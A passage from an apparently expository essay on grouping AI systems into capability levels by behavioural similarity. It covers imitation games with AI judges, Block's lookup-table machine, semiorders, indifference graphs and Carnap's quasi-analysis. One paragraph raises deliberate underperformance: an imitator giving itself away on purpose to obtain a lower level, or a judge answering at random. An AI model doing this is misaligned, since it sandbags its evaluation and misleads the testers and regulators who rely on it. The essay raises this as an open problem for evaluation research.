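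| Judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3 32B | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.297 | 0.287 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.432 | 0.567 | 0.556 | 0.446 | – | 0.135 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.517 | – | 0.452 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.517 | 0.500 | – | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.034 |

As the judge, Claude separated the two frontier models from the two weaker ones by a wide margin. With DeepSeek or Qwen as the judge, the pairwise relation showed no hierarchy at any tolerance above zero, and Qwen's scores put Claude last.

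Gemini accepted at most about 3% of any model's imitations, so its scores barely differ, yet the team found clear tiers in its pairwise results. The formula probably explains this. If f is always near zero, the judge's advantage is about ½q, where q is now the rate at which it accepts the genuine target. That rate is the same for every imitator, so the tiers would mostly show which targets Gemini recognises easily rather than which models imitate well.

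The number of classes therefore depends on how well the judge can tell systems apart. A poor judge puts them all in one class, and an extremely good one would put each in its own. The team suggests treating this ability as itself a measure of intelligence. That is reasonable as a test of judges, but a tester who wants levels still has to choose a judge.

A single judge does make transitivity easier to obtain. Let ζ now be the probability that D questions a supposed B exactly as it would question a supposed C. If A ≥ B at tolerance α and B ≥ C at tolerance β, both according to D, then (given mild assumptions about how the systems follow instructions) A ≥ C at

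ε = ½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β

With ζ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and β = 0.02, the bound is about 0.035. With ζ = 0.2, it would be useless. If a judge asked the same questions every time, ζ would be 1 and the bound would be the sum of the tolerances. But a judge with a fixed list of questions is close to a benchmark, which the imitation game was supposed to replace.

### Letting the imitator prepare

An actor may fail only because it has no experience of the model it has to imitate. In another version of the test, A first interviews a copy of B for up to 20 turns and then faces a fresh B as the judge. The interview should not make A do worse, since A can ignore whatever it learned. The team proves this for systems that do ignore it. If the interview changes A's behaviour with probability at most η, the tolerance needs to rise by at most η/2.

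Some models nevertheless did worse after an interview. The team read ten transcripts from such pairs and found that the actor had usually reduced the interview to a checklist or a caricature of B's style, which made it easier to catch. The number of questions also had an uneven effect. Gemini passed for Claude Opus every time if it had asked at least one question beforehand, but not if it had asked none. Claude imitated Gemini best after five questions and did worse with more or fewer.

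The length of the main conversation also matters. Claude judged Gemini's imitation correctly 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. Gemini fooled Ministral nearly every time, however many turns Ministral had. These runs were small, so the exact percentages mean little, but a result of the form "A ≥ B" clearly needs to include the number of turns allowed.

### Style and substance

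Much of what gives an imitator away is unrelated to capability. The team sorted 12,092 questions that judges asked in an initial set of 1,547 games. About 5,050 (41.8%) concerned things like identity, style, formatting and exact compliance with instructions. Only about 2,250 (18.6%) were substantive problems in mathematics, science, programming or reasoning. More than half of the questions in judges' opening messages included a probe of the first kind. In one game, Gemini asked its partner for a haiku about its "true, unedited underlying identity", and Claude, which was supposed to imitate Gemini, replied with a poem about being Claude.

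This is a serious problem if the game is used to define capability levels. As with comparisons of raw output, two equally capable systems can end up in different classes only because their manner differs. A system that copies another's manner may also pass without having to solve anything difficult.

In response, the team predicts that judges will have to ask harder questions as actors get better at copying style. It also wrote instructions that ban the use of stylistic cues. The judge may not ask about its partner's identity, developer or training, must ignore tone, formatting and favourite phrases, and must set at least one substantive problem. Under a stricter set of instructions, the judge must also ask the hardest questions it can solve or check itself.

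Such a ban is an improvement, but it works only if the judge obeys it. A judge that reads a solution also reads the prose around it, and may be unable to ignore that prose. A tester could enforce the ban by showing the judge only final answers. The game would then compare which problems two systems can solve, with the judge choosing the problems. That might be the most useful version of the game for setting levels, and it would still avoid a fixed benchmark whose answers can leak.

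Evidence from human imitation also suggests caution. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran 25,650 tests in which judges had to tell people's answers from those of AI systems in tasks such as conversation, captioning images and detecting objects. How well a system imitated people had very little correlation with its results on standard performance measures. (A later version, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, extends the work to 72,191 tests.)

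That is hard to reconcile with the Turing Scores' agreement with leaderboards. But half of a Turing Score comes from judging, whereas the systems in the human study got no credit for telling others apart, so the agreement may come from skill at judging. That skill can't fully explain it, since GPT-5.4 was a very poor judge but got the highest score from Claude.

In the human study, judges also detected AI more reliably when they asked the questions themselves. Judges who read finished conversations recognised AI participants as AI only 47% of the time. When judges could question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo directly, they identified the machine every time.

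### The machine that looks everything up

Suppose all these practical problems were solved and a system passed against every judge. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it might still have no intelligence at all. He imagined programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. For consistency, they give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. The machine stores this list. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

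The machine responds sensibly to anything said to it during the hour, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness in its replies belongs to its programmers. Whether behaviour is intelligent must therefore depend partly on how a system produces it. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls this the best argument against such tests.

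Block argued that his example works even if nobody could build the machine. His rough figures are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. But he held that the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly is about a concept, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, whether or not physics allows anyone to build it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* interprets the example differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

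Block's argument counts against treating indistinguishability as a foundation for understanding intelligence, which is how the team describes its larger project. It is much less of a problem for capability levels, because Block grants that the machine has the capacity to produce sensible replies. A level defined by behaviour requires only that capacity, so the machine belongs in the same class as Aunt Bertha for conversations of up to an hour. If a lookup table could write working programs or plan a cyberattack as well as an expert, a regulator would have just as much reason to care about it.

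The drawback of this reply is that the time limit and the range of questions become part of the level. Block's machine cannot respond after the hour is up, and any memorising system that people could actually build would run out of answers far sooner. A tester could not use such a system's class to predict how it would handle questions outside its list, which is another reason to use tasks that are new to the system.

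In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. An actor could similarly pass every question to a hidden copy of B and return its answers, and no judge could catch it. If "system" includes tools, then A with access to B is at B's level, and the experimenter should say so. To learn what A can do without B, the experimenter has to remove A's access to B.

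The opposite mistake, rating a system too low, is easier to make. Block distinguishes the capacity to act intelligently from the disposition to do so, since a system may be able to respond well but not do it, for instance because it believes that looking clever is against its interests. The Generalized Turing Test assumes that every participant is trying to win. An actor that wanted a lower level could give itself away on purpose, and a judge could answer at random, which would let every imitator pass. The paper mentions both possibilities but leaves detecting them to future work.

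## Checking whether similarity is transitive

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, used an example about coffee to attack the usual assumption in economics that indifference is transitive. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes the example. A drinker prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Somebody prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so that the last has five. The drinker can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, and so has no preference between them. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but the drinker prefers the first.

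Roberts (1970), in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?*, suggests that indifference may be more like closeness than like equality. Similarity between AI systems is also like closeness when it is judged within a tolerance. Suppose a developer updates a system every week and each version counts as similar to the one before. A rule that compares each version only with its predecessor would never assign a new level, however much the system improved over a year.

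### Semiorders

Luce kept the ranking and gave up the requirement that ties be transitive. Write x ≻ y for "x ranks clearly above y", and call x and y alike if neither ranks above the other. Luce called a ranking of this kind a semiorder. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified his conditions to three, which must hold for all w, x, y and z:

- x ≻ x is never true;
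- if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x;
- if w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Ranking above is still transitive. If w ≻ x and x ≻ z, the middle condition with y = x gives w ≻ z or x ≻ x. Since x ≻ x is impossible, w ≻ z. But being alike need not be transitive.

Together, the conditions forbid two patterns among four items. In the first, w ≻ x and y ≻ z, and each member of one pair is similar to both members of the other. In the second, w ≻ x ≻ y, and z is similar to all three.

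The reason is easier to see with numbers. Suppose f assigns each item a number, and one item ranks above another exactly when its number is more than 1 higher. In the pattern with two pairs, f(w) − f(x) and f(y) − f(z) both exceed 1, so their sum exceeds 2. The differences f(w) − f(z) and f(y) − f(x) have the same sum, so at least one of them exceeds 1, which means that w ranks above z or y ranks above x. In the pattern with a chain, f(w) is more than 2 above f(y), so no number is within 1 of both.

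Scott and Suppes proved the converse as well. If a ranking of finitely many items is a semiorder, then numbers exist such that

x ≻ y exactly when f(x) > f(y) + 1

The 1 in the formula is only a choice of unit. The earlier scores of 60%, 64% and 68% fit the formula once the tester divides them by the tolerance of five percentage points, which gives 12, 12.8 and 13.6.

The proof constructs a complete ranking from the clear differences alone. It places x at least as high as y if everything that ranks above x also ranks above y, and x ranks above everything that y ranks above. Suppose a tester knows only that the 68% system ranks above the 60% system and that the 64% system is alike to both. The 64% system must be higher than the 60% system, because the 68% system ranks above the 60% system but not above the 64% system. By the same reasoning, the 64% system must be lower than the 68% system.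 The result is a weak order, a ranking in which ties are transitive, even though likeness isn't.

Defining similarity by total score and a tolerance always produces a semiorder, so there is no point in checking that relation for forbidden patterns. The check is useful for relations not based on a single number, such as solving the same tasks, making similar errors or being mistaken for each other in conversation.

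### Why likeness fails to carry over

Similarity can fail to be transitive because small differences add up, as in the coffee example. This is the mildest cause, because the systems still lie along one line. A smaller tolerance changes where similarity fails, but the problem remains if the versions are close enough together.

Differences of profile are a more serious problem. Jamaica is like Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was like Russia because of their political ties, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The two similar pairs are alike in different respects. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) adapts this example from William James. *Similarity Field Theory* (Ng, 2025) makes the same point with another example. A lion is like a domestic cat because both are felines, and a domestic cat is a typical household pet, but a lion is not. *Logic-Based Similarity* (Antić, 2023)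 proves a version of this in formal logic. If two things are similar when the set of properties they share is as large as possible, in a precise sense, then similarity within a single structure is reflexive and symmetric but not always transitive.

AI systems with equal scores can easily be in this position. A system that does some programming and some chemistry may resemble both the programmer and the chemist of the first section, though those two have nothing in common. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, cites a widespread view among economists that intransitive indifference is more likely when options have conflicting criteria than when one option dominates the other. If that carries over to AI, testers can expect failures of transitivity mainly among systems with different strengths, and less often where each system solves everything its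 predecessor solved and a little more.

Likeness can also depend on the judge or the reference point. Tversky found that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. In his account, the more prominent item usually serves as the reference, and a variant is more like the prototype than the prototype is like the variant. His contrast model expresses this by comparing features. If the features are solved tasks, all equally important, the model becomes

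similarity of A to B = k₁ × (tasks both solve) − k₂ × (tasks only A solves) − k₃ × (tasks only B solves)

Suppose a small system solves tasks 1 to 3 and a large one solves tasks 1 to 9, with k₁ = k₂ = 1 and k₃ = 0.25. The similarity of the small system to the large one is 3 − 0 − 1.5 = 1.5, but the similarity of the large system to the small one is 3 − 6 − 0 = −3. With a cut-off of zero, the small system is like the large one but not the other way round. The relation isn't symmetric, so it can't give equivalence classes whether or not it is transitive. A judge that changes from one comparison to the next can also prevent a relation from giving equivalence classes, as the chess and poetry example showed for imitation.

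Ng gives a way to test the simple explanation that asymmetry arises because each item has a fixed prominence, which raises other items' similarity to it. Suppose A's similarity to B is 0.8 and B's to A is 0.4; B's to C is 0.6 and C's to B is 0.3; and A's to C is 0.8 and C's to A is 0.2. The scores from A to B to C and back to A multiply to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096. The scores in the opposite direction multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4, which is also 0.096. If the two products are equal for every three items and no score is zero, prominences explain all the asymmetry. In this example, the prominences of A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. If the products differ by more than noise would explain, no set of fixed prominences can explain all the asymmetry, and the tester might look for a basis of comparison that shifted between pairs.

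Sampling noise can make similarity look intransitive when it isn't. Suppose three copies of one system each have an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and systems count as similar if their scores differ by at most five percentage points. By luck alone, any two copies will differ by more than that about a third of the time. In about 22% of such experiments, two of the three pairs will appear similar and the third won't. More tasks or more runs reduce this problem, but not the others.

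The harm from noise depends on how the tester measures similarity. If the tester compares total scores, noise only moves systems along a line, and the observed relation is still a semiorder. If the tester runs a separate experiment for each pair, as in the imitation games, noise can also create patterns that would be impossible for systems placed on a line.

### Drawing likeness as a graph

Many measures of similarity don't rank the systems they compare. Error consistency, for example, gives a number to a pair of systems without putting either above the other, so there is no ≻ to check. Roberts (1968), in *On the Compatibility Between a Graph and a Simple Order*, instead represents indifference as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that are alike. The graph is an indifference graph if every point can be given a number so that a line joins two points exactly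 when their numbers are no more than 1 apart.

In 1969 Roberts worked out which graphs qualify. A finite graph is an indifference graph exactly when no selection of its points, taken with all the lines between them, forms one of the following patterns:

- a ring of four or more points with no shortcuts across it;
- a claw, which is one point joined to three others that are not joined to one another;
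- a net, which is a triangle with one extra point attached to each corner;
- a sun, which is a triangle with another triangle built on each of its sides.

A ring is impossible because the two neighbours of its lowest-numbered member must both have numbers at most 1 above that member's. The neighbours are therefore within 1 of each other and should be joined, but that line would be a shortcut, which a ring cannot have. A claw is also impossible. Its three outer points are all alike to the central point, so they must lie within 1 of it on either side, a stretch of length 2. But no two of the outer points are alike, so they must all be more than 1 apart, which requires a stretch longer than 2.

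A semiorder has two forbidden patterns, and drawing only their likeness lines gives the ring of four and the claw. The ring comes from two ranked pairs in which each member of one pair is alike to both members of the other. The claw comes from a ranked chain of three systems and a fourth that is alike to all of them. The graph doesn't show which system ranks above which, so the longer rings, the net and the sun must be ruled out as well.

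Claws are easy to produce. Suppose two systems count as alike if they share at least two solved tasks. A generalist that solves tasks 1 to 6 is alike to three specialists that solve 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, but no two specialists are alike, because they have no solved tasks in common. A claw may be less damaging than the other patterns, because it can still be represented on a line if each system has an interval instead of a single number and two systems count as alike when their intervals overlap. The generalist's wide interval can overlap three narrow ones that don't touch. No choice of intervals can produce a ring of four or more, a net or a sun.

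Bogart and West (1997), in *A Short Proof that "Proper = Unit"*, prove Roberts's result in a way that also settles whether a varying tolerance would help. They start with a claw-free graph that intervals can represent. They stretch some of the intervals until none lies inside another, then work from left to right, adjusting every interval to length 1 without changing which ones overlap. A single tolerance is therefore enough whenever no interval has to contain another. For instance, a tester might want a tolerance of one point near the top of a benchmark and five points in the middle. As long as no system's interval lies inside another's, some rescaling of the scores will give every system the same tolerance.

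### Four systems and eight tasks

Suppose four systems attempt eight tasks. P solves tasks 1 to 4, Q solves 3 to 6, R solves 5 to 8, and S solves 7, 8, 1 and 2. Two systems are alike if they solve at least two of the same tasks. The table shows how many tasks both systems in each pair solve.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
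| S | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

All four systems score 4, so comparing total scores puts them in one class. But P is similar to Q, Q to R, R to S, and S to P, while P is not similar to R, and Q is not similar to S. Whatever number the tester assigns to each system, at least one dissimilar pair will fall within the tolerance or at least one similar pair will fall outside it. For example, if P has the lowest number, Q and S must both be within the tolerance above P's number. They are then within the tolerance of each other, although they solved no tasks in common.

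Counting shared tasks is the special case of Tversky's model in which k₁ is 1 and the other weights are zero. The ring doesn't depend on this choice. The rule "alike if they differ on at most four tasks" gives the same graph, because neighbours such as P and Q differ on four tasks, while P and R differ on all eight.

A stricter rule doesn't produce useful levels either, although the current rule's leniency could contribute to the problem. P and Q count as similar even though their error consistency is only 0, the level expected by chance, compared with −1 for P and R. Requiring three shared tasks puts each system in its own class, requiring none puts all four in the same class, and requiring one or two gives the ring.

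Two numbers can correctly describe which of the four systems are alike, though one number can't. The first is how many of tasks 1 to 4 a system solves, and the second is how many of tasks 3 to 6 it solves. P gets (4, 2), Q gets (2, 4), R gets (0, 2) and S gets (2, 0). Two of these systems are alike exactly when neither number differs by more than 2. Their likeness is still not transitive. In his 1970 report, Roberts recommends this general approach of using several numbers for preferences that don't fit one scale.

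Without S, the other three systems would fit on a line, with Q between P and R. That line would not be a scale of capability, because all three have the same score. Tversky describes two ways that sets of features can represent a single dimension. Tones that differ only in loudness correspond to nested sets, in which each louder tone has all the features of the softer ones and some more. Tones that differ only in pitch correspond to a chain of overlapping sets. P, Q and R form such a chain, and S joins its ends. A scale of capability requires something closer to nested sets, where the higher systems can do what the lower ones can and more. Similarity alone also can't determine which end of the line is more capable, since reversing all the numbers leaves every distance the same.

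### Running the check

A tester who has chosen a likeness relation can check it in five steps.

1. Build the graph. Compare every pair of systems on the same tasks, with the same tolerance and, where there is a judge, the same judge. Record both directions if the measure has a direction.
2. Count the broken triples, in which A is like B and B is like C but A is not like C. If there are none, the relation sorts the tested systems into separate classes.
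3. If there are some, search the graph for rings of four or more without shortcuts, claws, nets and suns.
4. Repeat the search at a range of tolerances.
5. Repeat all of this on resampled tasks, drawn at random with replacement from the original set, and count how often each pattern returns.

The number of broken triples should be compared with the number expected by chance. If 60% of all pairs were alike and those pairs were chosen at random, then A would be like C in about 60% of the cases where A is like B and B is like C. A relation with the same share of similar pairs that also holds in 60% of those cases is therefore no closer to transitive than a random one. In the eight-task example, every possible triple is broken, although four of the six pairs are alike.

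Ng's framework instead gives a degree of transitivity, for similarities between 0 and 1. Each triple's score is the similarity of A to C divided by the product of the similarities of A to B and B to C, capped at 1. The degree of transitivity is the lowest score over all triples. If A's similarity to B is 0.8, B's to C is 0.9 and A's to C is 0.1, the degree is at most 0.1 / 0.72, or about 0.14. This method avoids choosing a cut-off, but one triple with a low score by chance can determine the result for the whole collection.

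Even a perfect degree of 1 doesn't guarantee separate classes. It requires only that A's similarity to C be at least A's similarity to B multiplied by B's similarity to C. If both of those are 0.9, A's similarity to C could be as low as 0.81, which is below a cut-off of 0.9. Taking minus the logarithm of each similarity turns this requirement into the triangle inequality for distances, which was already too weak to guarantee separate classes.

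With twenty systems, a computer can quickly search all 4,845 groups of four and 38,760 groups of six for patterns. Faster methods test the whole graph at once. *On Nontransitive Indifference* (Roberts, 1969) also gives algorithms for finding the numbers when they exist.

The result is hard to interpret because the chance of passing depends on the number of systems. Any graph of three systems fits on a line. With four systems, only seven of the 64 possible graphs fail (three rings and four claws), so a collection of four would pass 89% of the time if all graphs were equally likely. A large collection can fail because of noise alone. If noise produced a forbidden pattern in one in a thousand groups of four, a tester with twenty systems would expect to find about five.

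Varying the tolerance guards against passing the test through a lucky choice. The test always passes at very small and very large tolerances, so the tester should report the range in between. If one quantity underlies the comparison, the systems should fit on a line throughout that range, and their order should stay the same apart from ties and reversals of the whole line.

Resampling shows how far a pattern depends on a few tasks. Drawing eight tasks with replacement from the eight in the example preserves the ring only if each neighbouring pair still shares at least two of the drawn tasks. That requires exactly two draws from each of the four blocks 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, which happens about 4% of the time. Requiring only one shared task leaves the original ring unchanged, and the ring then appears in about 62% of resamples. With eighty tasks arranged in the same way and ten shared tasks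 required, it appears in about 99%. The eight-task ring is therefore a sound illustration of the logic, but it would be weak evidence if it came from real systems. Resampling tasks doesn't capture chance variation in the answers, so the tester also needs repeated runs.

### Which results allow a single scale

| Result | Does one number plus a tolerance fit? | Consequence for levels |
|---|---|---|
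| No broken triples | Yes | Separate classes, but in no particular order |
| Broken triples but no forbidden patterns | Yes | Systems lie along a line without separate classes |
| Claws but no other forbidden patterns | No | A line may still work if systems have different tolerances |
| A ring, net or sun that returns in nearly all resamples and repeated runs | No | No single line works, even with a different tolerance for each system |
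| Forbidden patterns that return only sometimes | Undecided | The tester needs more tasks or more runs |
| Likeness that depends on direction | Not yet a meaningful question | The tester has to fix the reference or require likeness both ways |

A negative result applies to the chosen relation at the chosen tolerance. The total scores of P, Q, R and S are still correct counts, but they can't explain which of the four systems behave alike.

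Even when there are no broken triples, the systems in a class may have no task that they can all solve. Ng recalls a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about three discs, each with two colours. Every two discs share a colour, but no colour is on all three. Similarly, suppose three systems solve tasks 1 and 2, tasks 2 and 3, and tasks 1 and 3 respectively. If one shared task is enough to make systems alike, the three form an equivalence class, yet there is no task that all of them can solve. A regulator who knew only that a system belonged to this class could not conclude that it could solve any particular task.

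## Forming levels when similarity is not transitive

A tester who finds that similarity isn't transitive may still have to assign levels. Suppose six systems, A to F, score 90, 87, 84, 81, 78 and 70, and two systems are similar if their scores differ by at most 4 points. Each of the first four is similar to the next one down, but A is not similar to C, and F is similar only to itself.

Behavioural similarity is not transitive, so no set of non-overlapping levels can match it exactly. Any rule for forming levels must put some dissimilar systems together, separate some similar ones, or let levels overlap.

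The table shows the results of applying six rules to the example, before and after adding a new system, G, which scores 74. G is 4 points below E and 4 above F, so it is similar to both.

| Rule | Six systems | With G | Equivalence relation? | What a newcomer can do to existing classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join all chains | ABCDE, F | ABCDEFG | Yes | Merge them, but never split them |
| Largest groups of mutually alike systems | AB, BC, CD, DE, F | AB, BC, CD, DE, EG, FG | No | Enlarge them or add others |
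| Same neighbours | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | Yes | Split them, but never merge them |
| Cut from the top | AB, CD, E, F | AB, CD, EG, F | Yes | Rearrange systems that score lower |
| Cut from the bottom | F, DE, BC, A | FG, DE, BC, A | Yes | Rearrange systems that score higher |
| Tiers by longest chain | AB, CD, E, F | AB, CD, EG, F | Yes | As for cutting from the top |

All six depend to some extent on the pool, meaning the collection of systems that the tester happens to compare.

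### Joining all chains

Chain joining puts two systems in the same class whenever a series of alike pairs connects them. It never separates alike systems, but it sets no limit on how far apart two systems in a class can be. A and E are 12 points apart but end up at the same level, and six of the ten pairs in their class are not alike.

G makes this much worse by connecting E to F, which turns the whole pool into one class that covers 20 points. A and F are now at the same level, although neither has changed, because somebody released a system that scores between E and F. Withdrawing a system can split a class. Without C, nothing in the original pool would connect A and B to D and E, so they would form two separate classes.

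The rule makes more sense where wide gaps separate different kinds of thing. *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?* (Leitgeb, 2008) describes how Carnap used it in the *Aufbau*, his 1928 book on building up scientific concepts from experience, to sort the qualities of experience into senses such as sight and hearing. Carnap expected no chain of similar qualities to lead from a colour to a sound. Gaps between AI systems are less dependable, because developers keep releasing intermediate versions.

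### Largest groups of mutually alike systems

Carnap had already worked out another method in a manuscript he finished in 1923, now available in English as *Quasi-analysis* (Carnap, 2022). It is for cases where the only information is a list of which items are alike. The method starts by finding every "similarity circle", a group in which all members are like each other and no item outside the group is like all of them.

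In the example, the circles are AB, BC, CD, DE and F. Two systems share a circle exactly when they are alike, so the circles keep all the information in the original relation. But the circles overlap, so B is on two levels, AB and BC. Adding G to the pool creates the circles EG and FG, and FG replaces F. No two of the original systems start or stop sharing a circle, so this rule is the least disruptive when the pool changes.

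Carnap wanted the circles to stand in for characteristics that nobody can observe directly. He tested the idea on twelve sounds, each a single tone or a chord. Two sounds counted as alike if they had a tone in common, but he gave the method only the list of alike pairs. It produced seven circles. Five corresponded exactly to the tones c, d, f, g and a. The circle for c, for example, contained all the sounds with a c in them and no others. The other two circles contained sounds with no tone common to them all, and the tone e had no circle.

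To deal with such cases, Carnap set four requirements for the characteristics that the method assigns:

- alike items share at least one characteristic;
- unlike items share none;
- items that are alike to exactly the same items have exactly the same characteristics;
- no characteristic is superfluous.

The requirement about superfluous characteristics removed both unwanted circles, because every similar pair in them also appeared in some other circle, but it could not restore the missing e.

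### Companions and imperfect communities

Goodman's two best-known objections to quasi-analysis, from 1951, concern the same kinds of failure. He called the first the companionship difficulty. The tone e occurs only in sounds that also contain c, so the group of sounds with e is part of the larger group with c. The method finds only the larger group, which leaves e without a circle.

This could easily happen with AI, because dangerous skills are often rarer ones that build on common ones. Suppose three systems can debug programs, and two of them can also write working cyberattacks. If sharing any skill makes two systems alike, all three are alike and form one circle. The two that can write attacks have no circle of their own, so the method misses the skill a regulator would most want to know about.

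The other objection is the difficulty of imperfect community, in which every two members of a group have something in common but the whole group does not. Leitgeb gives an example with six items that also works for AI systems. Suppose systems 1, 2 and 4 can program, systems 2, 3 and 5 can do chemistry, and systems 4, 5 and 6 can translate. Systems 2, 4 and 5 then form a circle, because 2 and 4 both program, 2 and 5 both do chemistry, and 4 and 5 both translate. But no skill belongs to all three. (The graph of these six systems is the "sun" that can't fit on a line.)

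Carnap's rule against superfluous characteristics removes this circle too. But if systems 2, 4 and 5 could also all answer legal questions, the same pairs would be alike, and the rule would then remove a real skill. We can't tell which of these two situations holds from a list of alike pairs alone.

Sometimes the rule doesn't even remove the false groups. Suppose there are four tasks and six systems, each of which solves a different pair of tasks. System 12 solves tasks 1 and 2, system 13 solves tasks 1 and 3, and so on. Two systems are alike if they solve a task in common.

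| Groups that share a task | Groups that share no task |
|---|---|
| 12, 13, 14 (task 1) | 12, 13, 23 |
| 12, 23, 24 (task 2) | 12, 14, 24 |
| 13, 23, 34 (task 3) | 13, 14, 34 |
| 14, 24, 34 (task 4) | 23, 24, 34 |

Each column contains every alike pair exactly once and no unlike pairs. Both columns meet all four of Carnap's requirements with the same number of groups, but every group on the right is an imperfect community. Carnap knew that a set of items could have several quasi-analyses. He recommended taking the smallest and thought the choice between equally small ones didn't matter unless there were outside reasons to prefer one. But the choice matters a lot to a tester who wants to know what a group of systems can do.

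### How much the objections matter

Carnap knew of cases like these but thought them exceptional. Leitgeb thinks Goodman was right about the problem, and argues that a person's actual experiences are extremely likely to produce such cases. He finds Carnap's yes-or-no likeness between two items too limited a basis, because it gives no degrees of likeness and no respects in which things are alike. But he doesn't think that comparing only two items at a time is the main cause of the failures.

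Rolf Eberle proposed a repair that uses a relation among three items: x is like y in a respect in which z is like neither. This would reveal the cyberattack skill, because the two systems that have it are alike in a respect in which the third is not, but it doesn't solve the general problem. Suppose four systems each fail a different one of four tasks. Any three of them have a solved task in common, but all four do not, so comparing three at a time would miss that they form an imperfect community. The same problem arises for five systems compared four at a time, and so on. According to Leitgeb, the main cause is that no likeness relation among any fixed number of items can carry all the information about which properties they have. David Lewis's proposal avoids this by letting the number of items vary. Leitgeb's own solution starts with particular instances of properties, such as the red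 in one part of somebody's visual field, instead of likeness.

Thomas Mormann defends Carnap in *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis*. He argues that critics overlooked the requirement that items similar to the same items must have the same characteristics, and that many of the supposed counterexamples, though not all, violate it. Goodman's three two-coloured discs are one such case. Each disc is similar to all three, so the requirement gives them identical descriptions, and the method no longer has to recover their colours. This is a fair defence of quasi-analysis as a summary of similarity, but the method still can't tell us what colours the discs are.

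The requirement was easy to overlook. Del Sordo and Mormann (2022), in *The significance of Quasizerlegung for Carnap's Aufbau and scientific philosophy in general*, point out that the 1928 book mentions only two of the four, and that the manuscript remained officially unpublished. Goodman had some opportunity to learn of it, since he and Carnap corresponded about the manuscript in January 1938.

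Mormann also plays down the fact that several quasi-analyses can fit the same data. In *A Representational Reconstruction of Carnap's Quasianalysis*, he compares the method to the representational theory of measurement, where more than one set of numbers can represent the same objects. The comparison seems weaker for levels than for scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit agree about which of two objects is hotter, whereas the two columns above disagree about which systems belong together. (Toader (2004), in *A diagrammatic reconstruction of Carnap's quasianalysis*, rejects both Goodman's interpretation and Mormann's.)

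AI testers are usually in a better position than Carnap because they have a record of which tasks each system solved, and they can read the groups in the left-hand column from it. Goodman's objections matter most when testers have only judgments of similarity, as in an imitation game where a judge says only "same" or "different".

### Same neighbours

Carnap's requirement about items that are similar to the same items can also be used as a rule for forming levels. A system's neighbours are all the systems similar to it, including itself, and two systems belong to the same level if they have the same neighbours. Goodman later used this rule for colours, and Luce used a version of it for semiorders. Having the same neighbours is always an equivalence relation, even when similarity isn't.

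The neighbours of the six systems are as follows.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D, E | D, E | F |

No two systems have the same list of neighbours, so the rule puts each in a class of its own. The rule never groups systems that are not alike, because every system is its own neighbour, so two systems with the same neighbours must be neighbours of each other. But here it also separates all four pairs that are alike.

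The classes also get smaller as the pool grows. A system scoring 91 would have the same neighbours as A and join its class. If a system scoring 95 then joined the pool, it would be similar to the system at 91 but not to A, so those two would no longer share a class. If scores were whole numbers and the pool contained a system at every score, each score would form its own class, and the tolerance of 4 points would make no difference to the levels.

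Merging systems that have the same neighbours does not make similarity transitive either. In Mormann's example of seven items, only two have the same neighbours, and merging them leaves six classes in a row, each still similar to the next. Mormann then ranks one item above another if its neighbours include all of the other's. For the six AI systems, this would put B above A and D above E simply because systems in the middle of a row have more neighbours, so the ranking would not measure capability.

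The rule is still useful for finding duplicates. If two systems have the same neighbours in a large and varied pool, they are probably close to interchangeable on the chosen tests.

### Cutting from one end

A tester can also start with the best system, put every system similar to it in the top class, then repeat with the best remaining system. Starting with A at 90, the top class includes everything down to 86, which is A and B. The next class starts with C at 84 and also contains D. E and F are each in a class alone. Starting from the worst system instead puts F alone, D with E, B with C, and A alone.

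Both versions keep unlike systems apart and use as few classes as possible. Any such rule needs at least four classes, because A, C, E and F are all unlike one another. But both versions also separate some alike systems for no good reason. B and C, whose scores differ by 3 points, share a class if the tester cuts from the bottom but not if the tester cuts from the top.

G joins E when the tester cuts from the top and F when the tester cuts from the bottom. The levels also depend too much on G's exact score. If G scored 75 instead of 74, cutting from the bottom would give F, then E and G, then C and D, then A and B. That one-point change, well within the variation a tester might see between runs, would give every original system except F a different partner.

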